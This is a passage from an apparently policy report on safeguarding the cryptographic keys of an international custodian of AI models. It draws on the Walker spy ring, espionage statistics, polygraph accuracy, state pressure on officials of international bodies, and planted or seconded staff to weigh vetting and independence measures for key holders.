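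Walker claimed that he mostly sold old key lists, which the navy guarded less carefully, and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. According to Naval History Magazine, few commentators are likely to believe this. But anyone who recorded the navy's encrypted messages when they were sent could decrypt them later with an old list, and Smith thinks many messages were months old by the time the Soviets could read them. For the same reason, a custodian has to destroy its retired model keys or guard them as closely as its current ones.

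Walker could copy documents easily because he was an armed forces courier, which let him carry them out of headquarters to his quarters, where he photographed them with a miniature camera. He left the film at hidden drop sites, usually no more than twice a year, and after the first weeks he didn't meet a KGB officer for a decade. When he had to show that his security clearance was up to date, he forged the paperwork with a rubber stamp from a local shop. He later served on the Niagara Falls, a supply ship that carried several months of key lists for other vessels.

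*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reproduces the abstract of a master's thesis in which Laura Heath, a US Army major, asked why a single sailor could defeat the system that sent orders to the fleet. Heath found that the navy's checks on people were cursory, often late and based largely on hunches. Far too many people could reach the keys, and several organisations shared responsibility for security, which left gaps between them. The audits could not have detected copying even in theory, because they could only confirm that every key list was in the safe, and a list that had been photographed would still be there.

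Former navy radiomen commenting on a post by Schneier (2005) complained that Heath had named the wrong machine, because the fleet broadcast used the KW-37, not the KW-7. One of them conceded that this doesn't affect Heath's argument about security, since Walker sold the keys to both. More importantly, Smith disagrees with Heath and believes the existing rules would have protected the keys if everyone had followed them. Heath's explanation fits the case better, because Walker was entitled to handle the key lists and only had to break the rule against copying them, and nobody could check whether he had.

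A hardware security module would have stopped this theft, but a custodian who writes down a password or prints a share of a key creates the same weakness.

### How the ring stayed hidden

Walker's wife, Barbara, found a bag of classified documents within a year of his first sale. He admitted the spying and took her to a drop. She did not tell the FBI until November 1984, long after their divorce. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and bore a grudge, and recommended no follow-up. About a month later, a supervisor found the report during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk. The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, after he left 127 classified documents at a drop site.

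The FBI could have caught Walker's spy ring a little earlier. In May 1984 Jerry Whitworth, a navy radioman and old friend whom Walker had recruited, began writing anonymous letters to the FBI in San Francisco offering information. He then lost his nerve, and the agents couldn't trace him. An accomplice who wants to get out needs a safe way to find out what punishment he would face if he confessed. A custodian could appoint an independent lawyer authorized to discuss terms with callers before learning their names.

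The navy also had reason to be suspicious. Soviet ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises, and from the early 1970s Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, noticed that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't have. Smith suggests several reasons why nobody seriously suspected the ciphers. There was usually another possible explanation, such as a careless conversation, and replacing the equipment on every ship would have been very expensive. The National Security Agency (NSA), which was responsible for the ciphers, may also have been reluctant to believe that its system had failed.

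Smith compares this with the German navy in the Second World War, which never realised that Britain was reading its messages. The German service that investigated the suspected leaks also ran the ciphers. A custodian should therefore ask someone other than its own security office to investigate a suspected leak. It would also have to investigate its staff before changing its keys. New American ciphers would have been of little use while Walker and Whitworth were still in post, because the two men would have handed over the new settings too.

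The KGB had told Walker never to confide in his family, and in 1977 his contact criticised him for bringing in Whitworth. Walker still recruited his son Michael, a clerk on an aircraft carrier who copied more than 1,500 documents, and his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor and owed him money. Recruiting more people brought Walker more material, but each person he approached became another possible witness. His daughter Laura, whom he tried to recruit while she was in the army, refused and later persuaded her mother to talk to the FBI.

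### Rules for people who handle keys

A month after Walker's arrest, the US defence secretary set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices under Richard Stilwell, a retired general. In *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the commission reported that people who handled cryptographic material faced no special eligibility criteria, however valuable the material was to an enemy. The Department of Defense had once required these people to have formal authorisation and sign a briefing statement, but it dropped the scheme in 1975 because the scheme covered hundreds of thousands of people and seemed to achieve little.

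The commission proposed a narrower "crypto-access" programme for people with long-term access to large quantities of keys or to especially sensitive ones. Members would have to be US citizens and agree to take a lie-detector test if asked. A small group is easier to check carefully, and a custodian with seven key holders would start with this advantage. But it should also vet the technicians who create, move and back up keys, since Walker's counterpart there would probably be one of them.

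The commission also wanted a general ban on working alone where top-secret material was used or stored, although the heads of defence organisations could grant exceptions. It suggested requiring two people to be present whenever classified documents were copied, and searching bags at the gates. Bag searches might have caught Jonathan Pollard, a navy analyst who carried out bundles of computer printouts for Israel, but they would not find a roll of film in someone's pocket.

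The armed forces adopted two-person integrity for cipher keys, under which nobody may have access to the most sensitive keys alone. A retired navy cryptologist who commented on Schneier's 2005 post recalls that most of his service's safes had a second safe inside. Half of the staff knew the combination to the outer lock and the other half knew the inner one, so somebody from each group always had to be available, which he calls a scheduling nightmare. A radio room with three shifts would need at least six people instead of three.

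This rule would have made it much harder for Walker to take key lists to his quarters. It would not have stopped two friends who held different combinations, and Walker easily found a friend who would help. A custodian that used the navy's arrangement would need to avoid splitting the combinations between friends, relatives or former colleagues.

Other changes reduced the opportunities for copying. The Department of Defense developed key lists that photocopiers couldn't reproduce, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, though a camera might still have worked. David Winters, another commenter on the 2005 post, credits over-the-air rekeying, in which a station sends new keys to other machines in encrypted form. Over-the-air rekeying addresses Heath's criticisms more directly than a second lock does, because fewer people handle a readable list and they have less to copy.

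### Americans who spied

Walker spied for an unusually long time and was paid unusually well. The US government founded a defence research centre because of his case, and researchers there have kept a database of spies since the 1980s to find out what is typical. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to compare 209 people by when they began spying.

| Main or only motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
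|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Resentment, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please somebody | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the most common motive in every period, but in the last it was only slightly more common than loyalty to another country or cause. Herbig warns that the coding of motives is subjective. Most of it relies on press and court reports, and spies tend to describe their motives in a favorable light after their arrest. The later figures also include more leaks and export violations, which may explain part of the change.

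Loyalty is harder to assess at a custodian than at a national agency, because nearly all staff will be citizens of states with an interest in the keys. Herbig's figures don't support excluding people because of where they were born. Divided loyalty played a part for 30 people in the latest group, and 13 of them were born in the United States.

The sums were mostly small. Herbig has payment figures for 172 people. Of these, 94 received nothing, including 46 whom the authorities intercepted before they could deliver anything. Of the 78 who received money, 60 got less than $100,000, and four, including Walker, made $1 million or more. The prices in the bribery model are therefore not a minimum. Real spies have often settled for much less, perhaps because they thought nobody would catch them or because money wasn't their only reason.

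About 58% of the spies volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the other 87, and friends or relatives recruited 30. The share of recruits brought in by friends or relatives rose from a fifth before 1980 to more than two-fifths afterwards. A custodian that watches only for approaches by foreign officials would therefore miss many of the people who might recruit its staff.

Volunteers are probably over-represented, however. The database includes only people the authorities identified, and an amateur who telephones an embassy while the FBI is listening is easier to catch than an agent trained by a foreign service. The same problem affects a finding that Herbig calls heartening, that the share who spied for at least five years fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last. Anyone who began in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015 isn't in the data, and nobody who began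 after 2010 could have reached five years by then. Long careers may have become rarer, but part of the drop would appear even if they hadn't.

Sixty-two of the 209 spies had no security clearance when they began spying, including 43% of the latest group. Some of the 62 passed on unclassified material, but 21 had an accomplice with access and ten sold what they remembered from an earlier job. Randy Jeffries, a messenger without a clearance, took home classified transcripts that he was supposed to tear up and gave the Soviets more than 40 pages. A custodian has to change every password that a departing employee might remember and keep readable material away from staff who handle waste.

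### Why coercion is rare in the data

Coercion was the main or only motive for five of the 209 spies, about 2%, and all five began spying before 1980. It played a smaller part for six others. Herbig explains the decline by noting that after 1989 communist governments could no longer threaten relatives trapped in Eastern Europe, and that threats to expose someone as gay became much less effective as homosexuality became more accepted in the United States.

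The low figure is good evidence that foreign services seldom relied on threats to recruit Americans who lived in the United States. It is much weaker evidence about a custodian, because some of its staff would have parents or children in countries whose governments wanted the keys. That is close to the situation that made coercion possible during the early Cold War. The database also leaves out people who reported a threat, because they never became spies.

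An intelligence service that wants documents for years needs an agent who keeps cooperating, and a frightened agent may confess at any time. Herbig cites a CIA study that describes how handlers reward and reassure their agents to keep them cooperating. But an attacker who needs a key only once does not need a lasting relationship, and in that respect resembles the gangs that kidnap cryptocurrency owners more than the KGB officers who ran Walker. Custodians should therefore use the espionage data to plan against recruitment, not to estimate the risk of coercion.

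### Friends, lovers and planted applicants

Cuba gained one of its best sources through a friendship between students. In 1984 Marta Velazquez, already a recruit of Cuban intelligence, met Ana Montes at a graduate school in Washington and recruited her. The two travelled secretly to Cuba in 1985 for training that included practice lie-detector tests. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading expert on Cuba and spied for 17 years before her arrest in September 2001. The public learned about Velazquez only in 2013, when she was living in Sweden and could not be extradited.

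A Cuban officer recruited Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, and told him to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. He joined the State Department, where he memorised information or took notes, and she typed them up at home. They took no money in three decades. People who begin to spy before they apply for a job show no sudden change in behaviour or wealth that a colleague could notice. A custodian would be especially exposed when it first opened, since it would have to hire its whole staff at once and rivals would know when to send candidates.

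Attackers can also hide who will receive the information. Tai-Shen Kuo, a New Orleans furniture importer who worked for a Chinese official, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped for a well-paid job after he retired. Kuo paid for trips to Las Vegas, talked about a future partnership and said the material was for Taiwan. James Fondren, a retired officer who was also a friend of Kuo's, wrote "opinion papers" for $800 to $1,500 each and later put classified information into some of them. Both cases began with favours that looked like ordinary consulting, much like the small-favour trap that RAND describes. A rule against paid outside work would let a key holder refuse early and without embarrassment.

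Rules that depend on honest reporting are easier to evade. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a top-secret clearance, had to declare his foreign contacts. In 2011, at 59, he began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese student and gave her classified information. When he declared her as a contact, he changed her name to a man's.

### Checking people before and during access

A background investigation is meant to identify unsuitable people before they see secrets. Investigators check criminal, employment and credit records and interview people who know the applicant. In 1985 the US military did all of this only for top-secret clearances. For a secret clearance, which 3.3 million people held, it did little more than search federal criminal and security files. According to the Stilwell commission, military departments and defence agencies refused 2.5% of first-time applicants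 in 1984, and the office that cleared contractors refused 0.2%.

A low refusal rate doesn't prove that checking is careless, because people with something to hide may not apply. The bigger problem is that the investigation takes place before anyone has access to secrets or a motive to sell them, as the U.S. Naval Institute points out. Walker had earned excellent reports, held a top-secret clearance and passed the screening for work with nuclear weapons several years before his money troubles. Just over half of the most recent spies in Herbig's data were at least 40 when they began spying, which leaves plenty of time for their circumstances to change after a first check.

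Reinvestigation repeats the check at intervals. In 1985 the United States required it every five years for about 700,000 people with the highest clearances, but investigators completed only some 27,000 cases a year, so one round would have taken 26 years. The reinvestigations had also led to very few dismissals. Even when reinvestigations happen on time, a person who starts spying soon after one has almost five years until the next. Walker's rubber stamp also suggests that employees should never carry the proof of their own clearance.

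Continuous evaluation is designed to detect problems that arise between checks. Computers constantly search criminal, financial and other records and alert an investigator to changes such as a new debt or an arrest. The Stilwell commission had asked for access to government databases for a similar purpose, and the United States has since moved most of its cleared staff to continuous checks. Such checks might have revealed Walker's debts in 1967. They are less useful for detecting cash collected from a drop site or somebody like Myers, who took no money. They also require access to each person's records, which an international body could not get without help from the governments concerned.

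Colleagues and relatives often know things that the records don't show. The commission found that in almost every recent case a supervisor had known about conduct that might have exposed the spy, yet only about 4% of cleared contractors had ever reported adverse information. Supervisors didn't want to damage a subordinate's reputation, and employers feared lawsuits. The commission proposed rewards for reporting and channels outside the chain of command, such as postcards and a telephone line.

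Tips make up 71 of the 258 known methods of detection in Herbig's figures, second only to surveillance with 83, and surveillance often starts because of a tip. The counts are incomplete because the authorities prefer to keep their methods secret. A custodian should open its reporting line to spouses and former spouses as well as staff. It should also have someone outside the office that received a report review any decision to ignore it, since only a routine file check saved Barbara Walker's report from being ignored.

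### The trouble with lie detectors

A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. It measures signs of stress, which can come from lying or from fear of the test. The Stilwell commission considered it the only available technique with a realistic chance of detecting spies in the most sensitive programmes, and wanted to expand its use. The commission favoured limiting the questions to espionage and leaving out private life.

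In 2003 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, showed why even a fairly accurate test works badly when spies are rare. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and compared a sensitive setting of the test, which treats mild reactions as suspicious, with a strict setting, which counts only strong ones.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
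| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

The test's sensitive setting catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of honest employees. Because there are 999 honest employees for every spy, only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy. The strict setting produces a manageable list of 41 suspects but misses most of the spies.

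Because a custodian has so few key holders, it would have fewer false alarms, but each would be more disruptive. If seven honest holders take the sensitive test, there is a 70% chance that at least one fails. If the custodian suspends everyone who fails, there is a 9% chance that it suspends three or more and can no longer use a 5-of-7 key. Repeating the test helps less than one might expect, because someone who was nervous the first time will probably be nervous again.

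Supporters reply that a test can be worthwhile even if it catches hardly anyone. The Stilwell commission argued that the possibility of a polygraph would alone be a powerful deterrent. The bribery experiments make this plausible, since a small risk had a large effect in them. But deterrence is difficult to measure because nobody can count the people who decided not to spy.

The bribery model gives a rough estimate of how much a test could add to deterrence. Suppose a bribed holder has an 80% chance of failing the test, and investigators find proof after one in ten of those failures. The test then has an 8% chance of exposing the holder. If the holder already had a 10% chance of being caught by other means, the total rises to about 17%, and the lowest acceptable bribe for someone with $5 million to lose rises from $560,000 to about $1 million. Most of this increase depends on the quality of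 the investigation after the test. The deterrent is stronger if holders wrongly believe that the machine itself can prove their guilt, though learning about its false alarms could weaken that belief.

A custodian that wants polygraph tests to deter spying should test people chosen at random and treat a failure as a reason to look at their finances and contacts, not as grounds for dismissal. The tests would mainly discourage untrained employees who are thinking about volunteering to spy. Cuba had Montes practise for the polygraph before she started work, and a government that planted an applicant at a custodian could do the same.

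## State pressure on international officials and the problem of vetting them

The governments that set up a custodian would include those with the strongest reasons to want its keys. Governments have pressured officials of existing international bodies, both privately and through public sanctions. Private cases seldom reach court, so some of the best known rest on one official's account or on unnamed sources.

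### Threats to three officials

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the chemical weapons treaty from The Hague. Its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. In 2002, while he was negotiating with Iraq to let inspectors in, the United States wanted him removed. In The Intercept's *We Know Where Your Kids Live* (2018), Bustani says that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, came to The Hague that March and gave him 24 hours to resign. Bolton allegedly added that the Americans knew where Bustani's children lived and that two of his sons were in New York.

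Bustani's son-in-law and two former colleagues remember him telling them about this remark at the time. Gordon Vachon, an aide who was in the room, recalls a threat to Bustani's reputation but can't confirm from memory that Bolton mentioned the children. The pressure to resign is therefore well supported, but the only source for the threat to the family is Bustani himself. When The Intercept asked for a response, the White House pointed to Bolton's memoir and did not deny the story outright. The memoir calls Bustani a "management disaster" and says Bolton offered him a dignified exit.

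Bustani refused to leave, and American officials turned to his staff and the other member states. *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (2002), an informal and unattributed account, describes a briefing for Americans who worked at the OPCW. Mahley reportedly told them that the United States would pay nothing more while Bustani stayed and was prepared to "bring the Organization down". If the OPCW closed, he reportedly said, Washington would try to arrange a "soft landing" for them, but if Bustani left, they should stay. The writer noted that Mahley offered nothing to staff from other countries.

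On 22 April 2002 the members removed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, as Brugger (2002) reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*. Removal required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so 48 of the 145 members were enough. The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, in *Judgment No. 2232*, later found the removal unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation, but he had already been replaced. The draft AI treaty would let two-thirds of the agency's council recall its director-general. That rule should count all council seats, so that a powerful state can't remove an uncooperative head by persuading the others to abstain. Counted that way, the Americans would have needed 97 votes to remove Bustani.

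Another alleged campaign targeted the International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Guardian reported in May 2024 that Yossi Cohen, then head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had threatened the court's chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, in a series of secret meetings. He allegedly wanted her to abandon an investigation into crimes in the Palestinian territories, and hinted at risks to her security and her family's. The Times of Israel's *Cohen was Netanyahu's 'unofficial messenger' to Bensouda* notes that the sources were unnamed Israeli and court officials. Neither Cohen nor Bensouda commented, according to The Wire. The Israeli prime minister's office dismissed the allegations as false, and no court has tested them. Bensouda opened the investigation in March 2021.

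Rafael Grossi, the Argentine head of the IAEA, has been publicly threatened. In June 2025 the agency's board censured Iran for failing to cooperate with inspectors, and Israel then attacked Iran. *IAEA chief gets special police protection over threats* (Gambrell and Liechtenstein, 2025) reports that Iran accused the agency of helping Israel but gave no evidence, and that top Iranian officials called for Grossi's arrest. The newspaper Kayhan called for his execution, and the senior official Ali Larijani promised to "deal with" him after the war, according to The JC. Sputnik's *UK, Germany, France Express Support for IAEA Amid Alleged Threats to Grossi* (2025) reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN said on 29 June that Tehran posed no threat to Grossi personally. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats the next day.

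By August an elite Austrian police unit was guarding Grossi. The IAEA confirmed the protection but said it couldn't confirm where the specific threat had come from. Iran International cites a newspaper report that a third party had warned Austrian intelligence of an Iranian threat. Iranian hostility is documented, but nobody has publicly proved a plot.

The threats resumed in November 2026. Mohammad Reza Naghdi, an adviser to the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, said Grossi "will get what he deserves", according to eju.tv's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026). Naghdi didn't explain what he meant. Grossi had just complained that inspectors still lacked access to Iran's nuclear sites and material. Earlier that month, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had accused him of passing information to the country's enemies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*.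 A custodian that refused to unlock a model for one of its members could expect a similar accusation.

None of the three officials gave in, but this is poor evidence that threats fail, because an official who yields and the government that made the threat both have strong reasons to hide it. All three were also well known, and other governments spoke up for Grossi. Few people would notice if an anonymous key holder gave in to a threat.

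Bustani's account also suggests a gap in the usual way of spreading risk. He was a Brazilian working in the Netherlands, so checking his nationality and workplace would not have revealed that the United States could reach his sons. Before appointing a key holder, a custodian should ask where the candidate's close relatives live, study and keep their money. It could then apply its limit on holders from one bloc to everyone that bloc can reach.

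### Sanctions on judges and prosecutors

The United States has openly pressured the ICC since February 2025, when President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on its officials. It sanctioned four judges in June, two more judges and two prosecutors in August, and another two judges in December. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer. Half of the court's 18 judges are now under sanctions.

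American officials say the court has no right to prosecute citizens of the United States or Israel, because neither country has joined it. They object in particular to the 2024 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and to an investigation in Afghanistan that could involve American troops. The court says it may try crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. The sanctions are a form of coercion whoever is right about the law, because they harm officials and their families to make the court change course.

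Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, described the effects to Amos (2026) for *There Are No Bricks Here*. The sanctions bind American companies and banks, but many foreign banks that do business in the United States go further than they have to. Prost has lost all her credit cards, including those from Dutch and Canadian banks. She twice sent euros from the Netherlands to a British bank, and each time someone along the route froze the money under the American order. A $15 payment for a French road toll failed, and a debt collector pursued her for it.

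Amazon closed her accounts. Some of her colleagues lost access to their iCloud files. Google may let a sanctioned person keep email but not extra storage. The court's then chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, reportedly lost his Microsoft email account in 2025, although Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

The sanctions also hurt officials' families. An American married to a sanctioned official needs a government licence to keep sharing a household, and Prost says buying groceries without one could lead to prosecution. Children of her colleagues lost their American visas. Prost finds the harm to families harder to bear than anything that happens to her.

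She continues to hear cases, and the court still gets thousands of job applications. A few people have left, including a senior British official whose family lives in the United States. Colombia and Tanzania withdrew their candidates in the current election of judges, and Prost thinks American pressure is the likely reason. It is hard to tell whether sanctions have changed any decision. In 2021, for example, a year after the first Trump administration sanctioned Bensouda, the prosecutor's office stopped giving priority to alleged American crimes in Afghanistan, citing limited resources.

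Sanctions can target all of a custodian's key holders at once, so the pressure on one holder isn't independent of the pressure on the others. A gang that takes hostages has to find and guard each holder's family, but a government can add seven names to a list in an afternoon, wherever the seven live. If half of the seven resigned as a result, three or four would be gone, and losing three is enough to block a 5-of-7 key. A government could also use sanctions to seek disclosure, by offering to take a holder off the list in return for secret help. The holder would then face a threat and a bribe at once.

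On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that either the court would end its threats "or we will end the ICC", as Lee (2026) reports in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*. The Treasury also licensed some dealings with the court, covering its computer services, its pension plan and, for 180 days, whatever it needs to keep operating, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). American officials said the 180 days were meant to give the court's members time to address US concerns. The court called the sanctions an attempt to obstruct justice.

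Prost points out that the government can withdraw these licences at any time and that no institution can function without a bank. The court is also trying to reduce its dependence on American technology, which Anderson (2026) examines in *US sanctions*. A custodian would find it easier to reduce such dependence before it opened than under a deadline. It needs banks in more than one bloc, enough cash to pay its staff for several months, and hardware modules that keep working if the manufacturer stops supporting them.

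The officials' lawsuits have had mixed results. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the court, sued in 2025 on free-speech grounds and received a licence within days. Prost and two other judges sued in June 2026, and a New York judge has since dismissed most of their claims. The surviving claim is that the order can't properly apply to judges, an argument a custodian's technicians couldn't make.

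Choosing officials whom one great power trusts wouldn't necessarily help, because a rival may then target them. Russia has convicted some ICC judges in their absence over the arrest warrant for President Putin, and Prost says a few judges are now targets of both Russia and the United States.

### A false Brazilian and lent officials

Governments have also placed their own people inside international bodies. In April 2022 a man using the name Viktor Muller Ferreira flew to the Netherlands on a Brazilian passport to start an internship at the ICC. Dutch intelligence had identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer, and the authorities sent him back to Brazil. He had spent about ten years building the Brazilian identity and had used it to study in Dublin and Washington.

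A Brazilian court convicted Cherkasov of using false documents and sentenced him to 15 years in prison, which an appeal cut to about five. The conviction established that his identity was false, but the allegation that he was a spy rests on Dutch and American investigations and on US charges brought in 2023. Cherkasov has denied being a spy. Russia said he was a wanted drug trafficker and asked Brazil to extradite him.

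The court had accepted him as an intern. His passport and degrees were genuine documents issued under a false identity, so a phone call to his university would have confirmed his story. Only an intelligence service could have discovered who he was. As an intern, he would not have controlled anything comparable to a model key, but he could have met people who did and learned how the building and its computers worked.

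The Soviet Union could influence the UN Secretariat in New York more easily, because most Soviet citizens who worked there were on secondment, which means that their government lent them for a fixed period and expected them back. The government chose the candidates, made them hand over part of their UN salaries and decided what jobs they would get at home. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens at the Secretariat were intelligence officers. The estimate came from the Soviet Union's main opponent, and Moscow rejected such accusations.

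Some cases reached court. In 1978 an American jury convicted two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, of buying secrets about submarine warfare. The Soviet government protested, and the following year it got both men back in a prisoner exchange. A third man, who worked for the Soviet mission, had diplomatic immunity and went home.

The United States also recruited international officials. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who had become a UN under-secretary-general, defected in April 1978 and later wrote that he had already been spying for the CIA for more than two years. Soviet officials said the Americans were holding him against his will. Shevchenko's UN post required him to be independent of both governments, but he took instructions from Moscow and passed secrets to Washington.

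Seconded officials can also lose their jobs if they break with their governments. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator and later programme officer at the UN, asked for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN did not extend his contract when it ran out that year, partly because his government no longer agreed to lend him. He challenged the decision and lost, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice left that result in place.

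A custodian will be tempted to borrow staff, because a few governments and companies employ most of the people who understand encrypted AI hardware. The IAEA already uses "cost-free" experts, who are paid by their governments. Such an expert could train the custodian's technicians or inspect its designs with little risk. The expert should not hold a share of a key, because their government is a likely attacker and would control the salary and career prospects that are supposed to deter them from taking a bribe.

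### Independence and secrecy on paper

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and obliges member states to respect the staff's international character and not try to influence them. The IAEA and the OPCW have similar rules. Article 100 gives an official a good reason to refuse a government's request, but it sets no penalty for a state that makes one. The Soviet Union, for example, had accepted Article 100 throughout the years when it chose, paid and instructed Soviet UN staff in New York.

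The rules on confidential information are more practical. The IAEA's agreements with states require it to protect commercial and industrial secrets that its inspectors learn. The newer agreements require strict rules for handling secrets, employment conditions that protect them, and a procedure for dealing with breaches.

The chemical weapons treaty's confidentiality annex is more detailed. Staff get only the information they need for their work, and each job description sets out what the holder may see. Employees sign a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing anyone to see confidential information about that state. If an employee leaks information, the director-general can discipline them and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them.

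A custodian could adopt most of this, with two changes. Five years of secrecy is too short for a key that protects a model for thirty. The annex also covers only people who disclose information, but a key holder can do the same damage by approving a request they should have refused. Notifying states in advance is the most useful part, because a government that knows something bad about a candidate can then say so.

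A requirement to notify states about proposed inspectors can turn into a veto over them. States may refuse particular IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors working there. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, condemned the decision. Iran said it was exercising its rights in response to Western governments' political abuse of the agency. Iran may have acted within its rights and still deserve the criticism, since its safeguards agreement let it bar the inspectors without proving anything against them.

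### Herman Simm

NATO has a much stricter system than any of these bodies. Each member's national security authority investigates its own citizens and issues their clearances. The other members have little choice but to accept the result, because no outside body can search all of the members' police and intelligence files.

Herman Simm, who ran this system in Estonia, began working for Russia's foreign intelligence service at about the time he joined the Estonian defence ministry in 1995. He had been a police officer in the Soviet period. At the ministry he became head of the security department, which protected classified documents and handled clearances. He was still working for Russia when Estonia joined NATO in 2004 and he became responsible for the alliance's secrets there.

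Estonian police arrested Simm in September 2008. A court convicted him of treason the following February and sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. NATO then expelled two Russian diplomats, which Moscow called a crude provocation. Simm's guilt is much better established than anything about Bensouda's meetings, though the full extent of what he gave away is still secret.

An ordinary spy in the ministry would have had to get past Simm's office. Simm could see who had access to what, learn about investigations and meet his counterparts from other countries as a trusted colleague. The other allies couldn't have prevented this by vetting their own people better. If each of NATO's 26 members at the time had a 1% chance of having a spy in a position like Simm's, the chance that at least one did was 23%.

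A threshold key is less vulnerable to this kind of failure than a shared document. Each NATO member had a copy of many documents, so one spy in one capital was enough to leak them. If seven countries each clear one holder of a 5-of-7 key, a corrupt office in one capital compromises only one share. The protection disappears if one person at the custodian manages the security files of all seven holders, because that person would know who has debts, whose marriage is failing and where everyone's children go to school. A custodian should split those files among several security officers and assume that a spy would find each officer as attractive a target as a key holder.

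### Who could vet a custodian's staff

A national government can check police, tax and intelligence records, which makes it the best-equipped body to vet its own citizens. But vetting also gives the government power over them. It decides which of them may apply, learns what could embarrass them, and can end their careers by withdrawing their clearance. A government that wanted to block the use of a key could do so by declaring its nationals unreliable on a pretext.

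The UN's opponents have put pressure on its staff, and so has an ally, the United States. In January 1953, during the anti-communist investigations in Washington, President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all Americans who worked for the UN. The UN had already dismissed American staff who refused to answer questions about communism, and its Administrative Tribunal later found in favour of eleven of them. In 1954 Ralph Bunche, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work as a UN mediator, had to defend his loyalty before an American board, which cleared him. The loyalty checks continued until the 1980s, when American courts found them unconstitutional.

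If the custodian did its own vetting, no single state would have this power, but the checks would be much weaker. An international body can interview candidates, call referees and ask for bank statements, and Cherkasov would probably have passed those checks. It can't search a police database, tap a phone or compel a neighbour to talk.

Joint vetting by rival states is a compromise. The custodian would do the interviews and basic checks, then send each candidate's name to several states, including some that distrust the candidate's own government. Suppose five states take part, and one of them, the candidate's own government, has planted the candidate. That government would report nothing if it did the vetting alone. If each of the other four independently has a 20% chance of noticing something, the chance that at least one does is 59%.

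Vetting by five states also lets them reject honest candidates for political reasons. If each state rejects 30% of honest candidates, only 17% get through, and the custodian would have to consider about 42 people to fill seven posts. The custodian could limit each state to two rejections without reasons in each round and require evidence for any further objection. The five states could then block at most ten people without giving reasons, so 17 suitable candidates would be enough.

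The evidence behind a state's objection to a candidate would often be secret, and the state wouldn't want to show it to its rivals. The UN has dealt with a similar problem. Before she became a judge, Prost spent five years as the UN's ombudsperson, giving a fair hearing to people whom the Security Council had listed as associates of al-Qaeda, often on the basis of intelligence they couldn't see. A custodian could appoint a similar ombudsperson to read a state's evidence, question the candidate and recommend a decision. States should send this person only the evidence that supports an objection, because full files on every candidate could be used to blackmail the staff.

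Joint vetting is still much better at finding a planted officer than at predicting who will give in to pressure. An honest candidate with a sick mother in Moscow, Beijing or Texas could receive five clean reports and still be coerced through threats to the mother.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Prosecution for official work | Doesn't stop sanctions or secret threats |
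| Moving and protecting close family | Threats from the home state | The new host gains a hold over them |
| One long fixed term | Pressure over reappointment | The holder still needs a career afterwards |
| Joint vetting by rival states | Planted candidates | Political vetoes |
| Holders from opposed states | One state collecting enough shares | Makes it easier to block the key |

Immunity normally means that courts can't try international officials for what they do in their job. It protects key holders from a host government that could otherwise arrest them for refusing an order. But it only works if states respect it, and an official's own government may not. In August 1979 the Polish authorities arrested Alicja Wesolowska, a Polish UN employee who had stopped in Warsaw on her way to a new post in Mongolia. A military court sentenced her to seven years for spying for a NATO country. The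 UN protested, but she remained in prison until 1984. A custodian should let its key holders refuse to travel home, and should suspend their credentials whenever they do travel there.

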